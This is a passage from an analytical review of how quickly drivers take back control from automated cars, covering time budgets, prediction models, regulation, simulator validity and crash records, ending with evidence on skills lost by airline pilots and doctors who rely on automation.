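Some people who don't respond in time would probably never respond, perhaps because they are asleep or haven't noticed the request. If 1 per cent of drivers would never respond and the rest follow the log-normal distribution above, 3.1 per cent fail to act within 7 seconds, 1.3 per cent within 10 and 1.0 per cent within 15. No time budget would bring the figure below 1 per cent. A better alarm might, and a car that can stop by itself would make a failure to respond less dangerous.

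### What a crash-free test proves

If no takeovers fail in a test of a time budget, the result only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If 1 per cent of takeovers fail, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. So 300 takeovers without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but they can't show that it is much lower. With no failures in n takeovers, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3 ÷ n. Showing that fewer than one takeover in 10,000 fails would therefore take about 30,000 takeovers without a failure.

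This calculation assumes that the takeovers are independent. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* reports no accidents in the Delft experiment, in which 57 drivers took over nine times each. That is about 500 takeovers, but a driver who copes with the first will probably cope with the next eight. If we count drivers instead of takeovers, the result shows only that fewer than about 5 per cent of similar drivers would crash in such a session.

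Small tests also tend to miss the slowest people. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the studies they collected had about 20 participants. A random group of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of including nobody from the slowest 5 per cent of drivers, and an 82 per cent chance of including nobody from the slowest 1 per cent. Even the groups of 64 in the test specified earlier, which are large enough to compare averages, would more often than not include nobody from the slowest 1 per cent. A 99th percentile estimated from such a group therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

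### Adding a buffer

Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and situation. They propose an adaptive one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is extra time that the designer chooses before the car issues a request. Other researchers had already used the same subtraction to measure how much time was left once a driver had taken over, but that shows only afterwards whether the driver had enough time. A buffer chosen in advance has to cover errors in the prediction as well as the manoeuvre.

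*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* divides the buffer in two. The safety buffer lasts from the driver's first action until the driver has finished avoiding the hazard, and the comfort buffer is the rest of the time budget. If a driver with a 9-second budget acts at 3 seconds and finishes changing lanes at 5.5 seconds, the safety buffer is 2.5 seconds and the comfort buffer is 3.5 seconds.

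Liang and colleagues estimated a suitable buffer by subtracting the takeover times measured in earlier studies from the time budgets those studies had suggested. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, so most of the time budget would be buffer.

The 6.00-second average is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. It comes from ten studies, whose buffers range from 3.9 to 11.9 seconds. The longest is from an experiment by Wu and others (2024), which suggested a 15-second budget. Without that experiment, the average falls to 5.3 seconds. Several studies recommended "at least" or "more than" a certain time, but the calculation treats these minimums as exact figures.

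The subtraction also uses average or mid-range takeover times, so a slow driver would get much less than a 6-second buffer. Adding 6.00 to 2.65 gives a time budget of 8.65 seconds, which would leave a driver at the 95th percentile of the log-normal example only 2.8 seconds after taking over.

A more basic problem is that recommendations depend on which budgets researchers choose to test. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not that it is long enough. Of the 11 studies in the review's table of suggested budgets, eight recommend the longest budget tested or a longer one.

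### Can a time budget be too long?

Liang and colleagues also propose that takeovers improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse, in an inverted U. If the request comes very early, drivers may see no hazard, take the request for a false alarm and go back to what they were doing.

The curve is a hypothesis, and Liang and colleagues call for experiments to test it. Their "outcome" combines safety with the driver's experience. In their explanation, safety and quality stay high after the peak, while the takeover becomes inefficient and less pleasant. So even if they are right about the shape, that wouldn't mean a long time budget is dangerous.

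Good evidence supports the rising half of the curve, since several experiments have found rougher or less safe takeovers with very short budgets. There is little evidence for the falling half. The eight studies that found their longest budget best can't show a decline, because they tested nothing longer. Wan and Wu (2018) tried budgets of up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. Liang and colleagues report that Wan and Wu found much longer budgets did not make takeovers significantly safer, which suggests a plateau. Yin and Pan (2020) found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

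Two other experiments come closer to the kind of evidence needed to support the hypothesis. Li and others (2021) tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* cites this experiment as showing that drivers liked 4 seconds best. The 2026 review, by the same three researchers, cites it as showing that 4 seconds was the minimum for an acceptable collision rate. Both could be true, but only the first would support a peak, and that peak would be in drivers' preference.

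In the other experiment, J. Zhang and others (2025) varied the interval between the two stages of a warning. Drivers were most satisfied with 7 seconds, and with 9 seconds they paid more attention to their non-driving task. This is the best evidence for a decline, because it identifies a way extra time could do harm. However, a driver who knows a second warning is coming has a good reason to keep reading that a driver who gets only one request lacks.

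Every driver in the Delft experiment had a 7-second budget, so the buffer was 7 seconds minus the takeover time. A driver who acted after 1 second, for example, had a 6-second buffer. The results appear to show a plateau, with the best takeovers at buffers of 5 to 6 seconds, but comparing long buffers with short ones means comparing fast drivers with slow ones, and probably easy traffic with difficult traffic. The comparison can't show how the same driver would have done with more time, and no buffer was long enough to reveal a decline.

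The same analysis also found that drivers with longer safety buffers braked harder and steered more sharply, probably because difficult manoeuvres take longer. It would be wrong to conclude that giving those drivers less time would have made their driving smoother.

A proper test would assign time budgets at random, for instance 5, 7, 10, 20 and 40 seconds, while keeping the hazard the same. It should also record how many drivers go back to their other task after the request, because that is how a long budget is supposed to cause harm.

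### The 7-second convention

Seven seconds is the most familiar time budget in takeover research, largely because Gold and colleagues used it in 2013. They compared it only with 5 seconds, so they could show only that it was the better of the two. In later reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues, Radlmayr and Bengler looked at 11 studies and considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while Walch and others looked at 17 and thought 10 seconds adequate. Radlmayr and Bengler's conclusion makes 7 seconds a minimum, but researchers often treat it as a recommendation.

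Whether 7 seconds is enough depends on what the driver has to do and how fast the car is going. Nobody crashed with 7 seconds in the Delft experiment, but 50 of 113 drivers crashed with 8 seconds in Schnebelen's harder scenario. Tanshi and Söffker, cited by Liang and colleagues, found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. A 7-second budget is useful as a standard condition for comparing experiments, but there is little basis for treating it as safe in general.

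Most drivers in the Delft experiment wanted more than 7 seconds. Their preferences roughly followed this equation, based on the median takeover time of each group:

preferred time budget = 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time

Someone who took 3 seconds to act would therefore prefer about 8.7 seconds in total. The researchers used these preferences to derive a simpler rule for an adaptive budget. The car adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. The resulting budgets differed from what drivers said they wanted by 13 per cent less, on average, than a fixed 7-second budget did.

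The rule can give less time to a driver who is expected to be slower. If the car predicts that a driver will need 2.9 seconds, the budget is 9.25 seconds, but if it predicts 3.1 seconds, the budget is only 8.40 seconds. This happens because the rule sorts drivers into two groups. The equation avoids the problem by giving these drivers 8.6 and 8.8 seconds.

The comparison with 7 seconds also makes the adaptive rule look better than it should. The researchers tested the rule on the same drivers' preferences they had derived it from, and they compared it with a fixed budget that most of those drivers found too short. A fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done just as well. Nobody has yet driven with this adaptive budget, as the researchers acknowledge, so there is no evidence that it makes takeovers safer.

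The car may also be unable to provide the time the rule requires. At 120 km/h, it travels 300 metres in 9 seconds. If it detects an obstacle 200 metres ahead, it can gain time only by slowing down, so the researchers intend their rule for non-urgent situations. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between cars about hazards, which would help with either a fixed or an adaptive time budget.

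### Predicting a driver's takeover time

Before it issues a takeover request, a car with an adaptive time budget must estimate how long this driver will need to take back control. The car can use its outside sensors to monitor the traffic, and cabin cameras or sensors to track where the driver is looking and what their hands are doing. It may also have data on the driver's age and experience. A model trained on earlier takeovers then uses this information to predict the time.

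Liang and colleagues consider the traffic situation and the position of the hands and feet well-tested predictors. Their text describes gaze as validated and ready for use, but their table lists it as "emerging". They treat heart rate and other bodily signals as optional because movement and other noise easily disturb them.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, divide the models into statistical equations, machine learning and cognitive architectures, which simulate how a person perceives, decides and moves. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and measured times, for some of the models they cover.

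| Method | Mean absolute error (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Models using brain activity (EEG) | 0.51–0.54 |
| Statistical model that adds together a curve for each factor | 0.72 |
| Neural network that reads a sequence of measurements | 0.91 |
| Neural network that combines heatmaps with other data | 1.25 |

Researchers tested these models on different drivers and tasks, so the table is not a ranking. Wu and colleagues also list a machine-learning model with an error of 0.15 seconds, far lower than the rest.

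A prediction error of less than a second can only be judged against a baseline. In the log-normal example, predicting the median of 2.7 seconds for every driver would give an average error of 1.09 seconds, so a model with an error of 0.91 seconds on those drivers would be only a modest improvement. The spread of takeover times differs between experiments, so each paper should report the error of a constant guess on its own data.

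Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, trained a machine-learning model to predict the average takeover time of a group. They used 519 of the averages that Zhang and colleagues had collected, leaving out the 19.79-second average as an outlier. The most useful inputs were the urgency of the situation, the time budget and the average age of the participants. The mean absolute error was 0.51 seconds, but a group's average is easier to predict than one person's time because individual differences largely cancel out. Ayoub and colleagues say the model may not be suitable for working out how much time a safe takeover needs.

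Its errors were also largest for slow takeovers, where they matter most. The mean absolute error was 0.20 seconds for average takeover times of up to 2 seconds, and 0.34 seconds for those of up to 4 seconds. If the same model produced all the published figures, the error for the 66 averages above 4 seconds works out at about 1.6 seconds. Slow takeovers are rare in the data, so the model has few examples to learn from.

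Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018) modelled 753 individual takeovers from six simulator experiments. According to Ayoub and colleagues, the model's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.81 seconds. The model explained 43 per cent of the variation in takeover time. All six experiments used the same kind of event, two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so the model might do worse with other kinds.

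Models of this kind treat a prediction that is a second too short as no worse than one that is a second too long. For a time budget, the first can cause a crash, while the second usually means only an early request. It would be safer to predict a time that the driver is very likely to beat. Quantile regression does this by penalising the two errors differently. If q is the prediction and t the driver's actual time, the penalty for the 99th percentile is:

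- 0.99 × (t − q) if the driver is slower than predicted
- 0.01 × (q − t) if the driver is faster

The loss function penalizes a prediction that is too short 99 times as heavily as one that is too long by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up until only about one takeover in 100 exceeds it. Researchers can check this on drivers whose data weren't used to fit the model. In 1,000 takeovers, about ten should take longer than predicted. If 50 do, the model is unsafe, no matter how small its average error is.

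The time budget also affects the takeover time it is supposed to allow for. Ayoub and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which each extra second of warning lengthened takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Suppose a driver needs 3.0 seconds to take over when given 7, and 0.25 seconds more for each second added. If the car adds a 6-second buffer, it first calculates a budget of 9 seconds. But with 9 seconds the driver will take 3.5, so the budget has to be 9.5, which lengthens the takeover time again. Repeating the calculation eventually gives a takeover time of about 3.7 seconds and a budget of about 9.7. If the car stopped at the first step, the driver would have a buffer of 5.5 seconds instead of 6.

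Predictions are likely to be less accurate in a moving car than in these studies. Most of the data come from simulators. Wu and colleagues point out that eye trackers lose calibration during long sessions and that some models may need too much computing power to run quickly in a car. They describe one model that sorted drivers into categories and was wrong 22.5 per cent of the time offline but 37.7 per cent online. A driver can also put down a phone, or pick one up, just after the car has made its prediction.

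### What the rules require

If a driver is slow to take over, UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to strengthen its warning and, if the driver still does nothing, begin to stop itself, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the takeover request. It doesn't require the car to predict how long anyone will take.

The 10 seconds is therefore how long the car must wait for the driver before it begins to stop on its own, rather than a time budget in the sense used in experiments. In the log-normal example, about one driver in 370 would take longer than that, but the car would then come to a stop rather than hit an obstacle. Stopping on a motorway is still dangerous, particularly because of traffic behind. Wu and colleagues warn that many cars stopping at once could cause congestion or crashes.

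Waiting 10 seconds before stopping also requires a long stretch of road. At 120 km/h, the car covers 333 metres during the wait and, if it then brakes at 4 m/s², another 139 metres before it stops, or 472 metres in all. The car can allow that much distance before a motorway exit because it can find the exit on a map. In Gold's simulator, the wreck came into view 233 metres ahead, so the car would have reached it 3 seconds before the stopping manoeuvre was allowed to begin. For a hazard like that, a driver who doesn't respond depends entirely on the car's emergency braking or steering.

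A Council of the EU document lists Regulation 157 among the rules up for amendment at a UN meeting in June 2026, so manufacturers need to check the latest version. At the same meeting, a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The new regulation takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

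Legally, the regulation is still a draft. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries party to the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

The new regulation takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a safety case, the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Some provisions may also matter for takeovers, although news reports emphasise driverless cars. A May 2026 proposal to amend the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), refers to gaze directed at the area relevant to the driving task. It also replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with wording about a fallback to a "mitigated risk" condition.

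A manufacturer whose safety case relies on people taking over will need evidence about the slowest drivers and those who never respond. Even if all 300 takeovers in a test succeeded, the true failure rate could still be almost one in every 100 requests. The manufacturer would then have to test many more drivers, or show that the car can keep its occupants and the traffic behind it safe when nobody takes over.

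## Checking laboratory results against real roads

Most of the takeovers that a manufacturer could cite took place in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may therefore feel less need to hurry, which would make simulator takeovers slower than real ones. But participants also know they are being tested and probably expect something to go wrong, which would make them take over faster.

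Simulators also leave out habit and boredom. An owner may have used the system for months without needing to intervene, and may be an hour into a dull journey when it fails. Most participants in simulator studies have only just started using the system. These influences have opposing effects, so we can only find out how far simulator results apply to real roads by comparing the two.

### Better simulators and real cars

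Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues graded each study's equipment and found almost no correlation between its fidelity and the average takeover time (r = −.04). Takeovers averaged 2.67 seconds with low-fidelity equipment, 2.84 with medium and 2.57 with high. With so few real-car studies, this is weak evidence that a low-fidelity simulator predicts behaviour on the road as well as a high-fidelity one.

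But 40 of the 45 studies in the high-fidelity group used moving simulators and only five used real cars, so the correlation mostly compares simulators with one another. If takeovers were one second faster in real cars, and the five real-car studies supplied a ninth of the group's results, they would lower the group's average by only 0.11 seconds. The simulators could also all share the same error, since none of them puts anyone in danger.

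A simulator has *absolute validity* for takeover time if drivers take as long to take over in it as they do on the road, and *relative validity* if a change, such as handing the driver a phone, has a similar effect in both places. Zhang and colleagues think simulator studies may get the direction of an effect right even when the times are wrong.

### The same request in a simulator and on a motorway

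In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) directly compared 26 people driving in a stationary simulator with 12 others driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on two English motorways. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked the driver to take back control or hand it over to the car. There was no emergency, and drivers were told to comply only when they felt it was safe.

| | Simulator (seconds) | Motorway (seconds) |
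|---|---|---|
| Median time to take back control | 4.56 | 3.08 |
| Median time to hand over control | 4.20 | 3.18 |
| Longest time to take back control | 25.75 | 15.41 |

The motorway drivers took back control about 1.5 seconds sooner than those in the simulator. The danger of a real road may explain some of this, and Eriksson and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people also responded faster on the road when using in-car equipment. But the groups also differed in other ways. Drivers in the simulator could take control only by pressing a button on a central touch screen, whereas those in the Tesla could brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel. The motorway drivers had also used driver assistance before and had taken extra training for insurance reasons. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 1.5 seconds came from being on a real road.

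Eriksson and colleagues conclude that the simulator has strong relative validity, because takeover times in the simulator and on the road correlated at .97. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, since different people drove in each setting. The researchers matched the groups for age, gender and experience, sorted each group's times from fastest to slowest, and then correlated the two lists. Any two lists sorted this way tend to correlate strongly, even when the quantities in them are unrelated.

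The simulator fails a small test of relative validity based on the medians. In the simulator, taking back control took 0.36 seconds longer than handing it over, but on the motorway it took 0.10 seconds less. This isn't strong evidence against simulators, because the differences are small and the controls were not the same.

The motorway drivers faced the danger of real driving, but a request at least every 45 seconds gave them little chance to get bored, fall into habits or forget about the test. The 15-second takeover is also hard to interpret, because the driver may have been waiting for a safe moment, as the instructions allowed.

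Distracting drivers is safer on closed test tracks than on public roads. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists a track study by Blanco and others in which drivers dealt with email, set up a GPS or searched the internet. Their average takeover times were between 0.7 and 3.6 seconds, a range wide enough to agree with many simulator results. The same list wrongly describes Eriksson's motorway drive as a closed-track test.

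### Takeovers by professional test drivers

Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and others of 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded on real roads. The average takeover time ranged from 0.83 seconds at one company to 3.10 seconds at another. The overall average of 1.14 seconds is less than half the 2.72-second average in the 2019 meta-analysis. Liang and colleagues treat this gap as a sign that times from real cars and simulators can differ substantially.

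The gap probably has more to do with the drivers than with the road. California used to require companies testing automated cars to report how quickly drivers took control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) report in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* that the companies avoided hiring software specialists as drivers because they wanted an ordinary driver's view of the car. But unlike an owner who is reading a message, these drivers had rigorous training, including tests in simulated rain, and their job was to stay constantly alert and take over whenever they felt it necessary.

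Dixit and colleagues analysed 652 takeovers after system failures, all from Google and Mercedes-Benz. Test drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take over at one company and 0.84 at the other, almost the same as the 0.87 seconds that people took to brake for a conspicuous stop sign in one experiment in the meta-analysis. Participants in an experiment can evidently be as fast as test drivers if they are equally ready to act.

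The cars also failed at very different rates. Mercedes-Benz reported 980 disengagements (occasions when the automation switched off or the driver took over) per 1,000 miles, while Google reported about 1.1. With a disengagement about once a mile, Mercedes-Benz's drivers are very unlikely to have become complacent. Google's cars drove 92 per cent of the miles that all the companies reported, but 487 of the 652 takeovers happened in Mercedes-Benz's cars. Pooling the records therefore gives most weight to drivers whose cars failed very often, who are the least like owners of a reliable system. Only 13 of the takeovers happened on highways or motorways, the setting for most of the simulator experiments described above.

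Even the similarity between the two companies may be misleading. The standard deviation of the takeover times was 0.53 seconds for Google and 0.90 seconds for Mercedes-Benz. If the times were log-normal, one takeover in 100 would take longer than about 2.7 seconds for Google and about 4.4 seconds for Mercedes-Benz.

Dixit and colleagues expect owners to take back control more slowly than test drivers. They cite research on ordinary braking in which drivers took about 0.27 seconds longer to react in their own cars than in test cars. They also found that test drivers' takeover times rose as the cars covered more miles, which they attribute to growing trust. Trust is a plausible explanation but may not be the only one, because the technology was changing at the same time.

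### Warnings that come too late

The Californian times start when the car alerts the driver, so they can't show whether the alert came early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of this on a closed track in Chengdu. Two Level 2 cars entered six combinations of bend and speed with their driver assistance on. They gave a lane-departure warning in four of the 12 cases:

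| Car | Radius of bend | Speed | Warning before leaving the lane | Distance covered in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 metres | 90 km/h | 0.79 seconds | 20 metres |
| A | 250 metres | 120 km/h | 0.42 seconds | 14 metres |
| A | 500 metres | 120 km/h | 0.48 seconds | 16 metres |
| B | 250 metres | 120 km/h | 0.47 seconds | 16 metres |

Car A's average is 0.56 seconds, but Car B's 0.47 seconds comes from the sharpest bend at the highest speed, where staying in the lane requires a sideways acceleration of about 4.4 m/s². That is more than twice the peak in the smooth lane change described earlier. Few people would choose to take the bend so fast, so the figure is a poor guide to how Car B behaves in ordinary driving.

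Neither car issued a takeover request in any of the tests, so the researchers treated the lane-departure warning as one. Whenever this warning sounded, the lane-keeping functions switched off at once, so the warning was worse for the driver than its timing suggests.

A driver who waits for a warning like this will nearly always be too late. Even a test driver who responds in 0.84 seconds would usually act after the car had crossed the line. At 120 km/h with 0.47 seconds' warning, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds would travel about 75 metres outside the lane before responding. Level 2 drivers are supposed to watch the road and correct the steering before any warning sounds, but the tests show that the warning gives little protection to those who don't.

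Each car also went through eight tests with an obstacle ahead. In nine of the 16 cases, the car failed to recognise the obstacle and so gave no warning. Neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box at 60 km/h.

The paper concludes that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to deal with an obstacle and 1.87 seconds to deal with a lane departure, but these figures shouldn't be used as safe warning times. The 4.12 seconds adds 1.40 seconds to the 2.72-second average from the 2019 meta-analysis, which comes almost entirely from simulators. The 1.40 seconds is how long before impact the test drivers stepped in, on average, when the car missed an obstacle. They had been told to wait until a collision was no more than 2 seconds away, so it partly measures how well they followed instructions. The 1.87 seconds adds the same 1.40 seconds to Car B's 0.47-second warning,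 which the paper itself treats as dangerously short.

Only two drivers took part, both young, experienced and fully briefed. The researchers left out distraction and fatigue for safety reasons. In real cars, the takeovers that researchers most need to observe are often too dangerous to stage.

### Reconstructing two crashes

Crash investigations can cover situations that experimenters can't safely stage. According to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that driving automation often failed to recognise or respond to particular situations, while drivers who relied on it too heavily were distracted. The paper also gives second-by-second timelines of two crashes in 2022, both involving Level 2 systems that gave no warning.

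In October, a car steered itself onto a curved motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its steering assistance switched off 2.4 seconds before impact, and the rest of the system 1.75 seconds before. The driver braked and steered 0.75 seconds before the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

This takeover took 1.65 seconds from the loss of steering assistance, which is faster than the average in most experiments. But a driver who was watching the road might have noticed earlier that the car was entering the bend too fast. An investigator therefore needs to establish when the danger first became apparent, as well as how quickly the driver responded to the failure.

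In December, a car ran into a works vehicle on an urban expressway at night. The road was straight and lit, nothing blocked the view, and the works vehicle had its tail lights on. The timeline starts 10 seconds before impact, when the car was 250 metres away, and shows the driver taking over 1.49 seconds before impact. The works vehicle was probably visible for most of the 8.5 seconds in between, although the timeline doesn't show when it first came into view or where the driver was looking.

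The last part of this timeline can't be right. It puts the car 7 metres from the works vehicle when the driver took over. The car had just covered 55 metres in 2.2 seconds, an average of 25 m/s. Even if it had been braking at 10 m/s², it would have travelled about 26 metres in the next 1.49 seconds. Either the driver acted later than the timeline indicates or the car was further away. Checking times against distances and speeds takes a few minutes, and investigators should do it before they calculate a takeover time.

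### Which takeovers get recorded

Even a perfect set of crash timelines can't show how often takeovers fail. Suppose owners face 10,000 silent failures, deal with 9,950 of them and crash in the other 50. The crash records will contain only the 50 late or missing responses, although 99.5 per cent of takeovers succeeded. If a better warning then halves the number of crashes, every takeover in the new records will still be a failure. Researchers need a count of successful takeovers to estimate the risk, and at least the distance driven with the system on to compare crash rates.

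The rule for including a crash also affects which takeovers are counted. In both of the 2022 crashes, the automation was already off at impact. Dixit and colleagues list 12 crashes during the Californian tests, and in three of them the driver had switched the automation off moments earlier. A database of crashes with the automation active at impact would leave out all five, even though such a database should include late takeovers.

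Some company reports lack precise takeover times. Tesla reported that it had no disengagements and supplied no other data. Several companies gave only an upper limit for each takeover time, such as "less than 1 second", so Dixit and colleagues could analyse the times from only two companies.

The larger gap is that a driver who takes over before any alert has no takeover time under the Californian definition. Google reported 69 takeovers that its drivers started for safety reasons, and its simulations found that 13 of these would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. These takeovers are among the most informative in the records because the driver had to notice the problem unaided, but the average takeover times leave them out. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, a study of 159,840 Californian disengagements, also stresses the need to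 separate those started by the car from those started by the driver.

Asking drivers what happened is an unreliable way to fill these gaps. Favaro and colleagues had 40 people take over on a bend in a simulator. The car left its lane unintentionally in 69 per cent of cases, yet all but one driver described the takeover as successful. Most drivers first accelerated and steered, and 32 per cent of those later said they had braked. An investigator who relied on interviews could easily record braking that did not happen.

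### A fairer comparison

To check a simulator, researchers should give the same people the same task in both settings, with the same controls and the same rule for stopping the clock. Half should start in the simulator and half in a real car on a closed track, because people get faster with practice. Suppose average takeover times in the simulator are 2.4 seconds without a phone and 3.4 with one, while those on the track are 1.9 and 2.9. The simulator's times are half a second too long in both conditions, but it correctly measures the phone's effect as 1 second. If the track times were 1.9 and 2.3, the phone's real effect would be 0.4 seconds, and the simulator would be exaggerating it.

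Even a track test can't reproduce the habits drivers form over months of using automation. To study those habits, researchers have to record owners in their own cars, with cameras facing the road and the driver, and include every takeover, even those without a prior alert. They can then time each response from when the hazard came into view and compare it with the same owner's responses when driving manually.

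## Measuring skills lost through long use of automation

A driver who takes over more clumsily after a year of using automation may not know what is happening on the road when the car hands back control, or may no longer drive as well as before. A clearer warning can help with the first problem, but the driver needs practice to regain a lost skill.

A single test session is too short for skills to fade, so a poor takeover during the session mostly reflects what the person knew about the situation. Researchers need other study designs to find out whether long use of automation has weakened the skill itself.

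### Three ways to look for lost skill

Researchers can test the same people before and after a long period of automation. But other things also change over that time, including the equipment, the work and people's familiarity with the test. A comparison group who keep working by hand helps researchers account for these changes. If the automation users' scores fall from 80 to 70 and the comparison group's from 80 to 77, automation probably caused about 7 of the 10 points lost.

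Comparing people who use automation with people who don't is quicker. But those who choose automation may have been less skilled to begin with, and the two groups' jobs may differ in other ways. Long-haul pilots, for instance, make few landings however much they use the autopilot.

The third design is to take the automation away and measure how well people perform without it. A poor result doesn't show that they were ever better, and people may also do badly because the controls are unfamiliar or because they make less effort without the help they had expected. The strongest test would combine all three designs by testing everyone's manual performance, assigning them at random to months of automated or manual work, and then testing their manual performance again. None of the studies below does this.

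### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, started from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and others, who trained pilots until they were proficient and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. Airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly but mostly supervise the automation.

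Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a full simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, by hand with an automatic throttle and a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and by hand without either aid. On arrival at the airport, they missed 8 per cent of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot, 23 per cent by hand with the two aids and 15 per cent by hand without them. The differences were not significant, though Casner and colleagues suspect problems with the automatic throttle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot is off. After an abandoned landing, the pilots missed 12 of 32 speeds in one manual condition and 2 of 32 in the other, but the paper's text and table appear inconsistent about which condition had more misses.

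Casner and colleagues conclude that these hand-eye skills were mostly intact, if a little rusty. That conclusion is reasonable for course-keeping, where pilots made hardly any serious errors, but a sample of 16 pilots is too small to rule out a moderate decline in speed control.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but four failed to set the final approach course, seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, three descended too low and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no errors. All 16 had learned this kind of navigation in their early training, but none still practised it.

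The experimenters also made three instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures:

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

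So noticing the problem was not the main difficulty. Pilots who said their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because pilots rehearse a few familiar failures in training. A test of this skill should use a failure that the pilot hasn't rehearsed.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the experiment can't show how much their skills had declined. They were also flying into an airport most of them didn't know, with a copilot who had been told not to point out mistakes, so some of them might have made the same errors 20 years earlier.

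The experiment also does not fully separate lost skill from lost awareness. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56) and set off more stall warnings (r = .76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the flight computer let their skills fade. The pilots may also have lost track of where they were during the test.

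Rules on recent flying experience would not have caught these problems, since the 16 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots could still fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but could fly under the more mentally demanding instrument rules only if they had flown in the past six months. Casner and colleagues recommend some extra practice without the autopilot or flight director, and either more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis or more active monitoring of the automation. A rule that counts practice in each skill would fit their results better than one that counts time since the last flight.

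### Doctors working without AI

The best-known evidence from outside aviation concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics then used the system on some dates and not others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

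In the three months before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations done without AI (p = .009). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This design has an advantage over most takeover tests because each examination starts afresh, so the doctor has no half-finished task to catch up on. A lower detection rate therefore can't come from losing track while the AI was in charge, but it may still reflect a change of habit more than a loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it.

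The more serious objection is that the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been hurrying, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The reason for the examination was also unknown for more than a third of patients. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

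Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4, which was not a statistically significant change. Unusually high scores tend to drop back towards the average when measured again, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the clinics that started highest.

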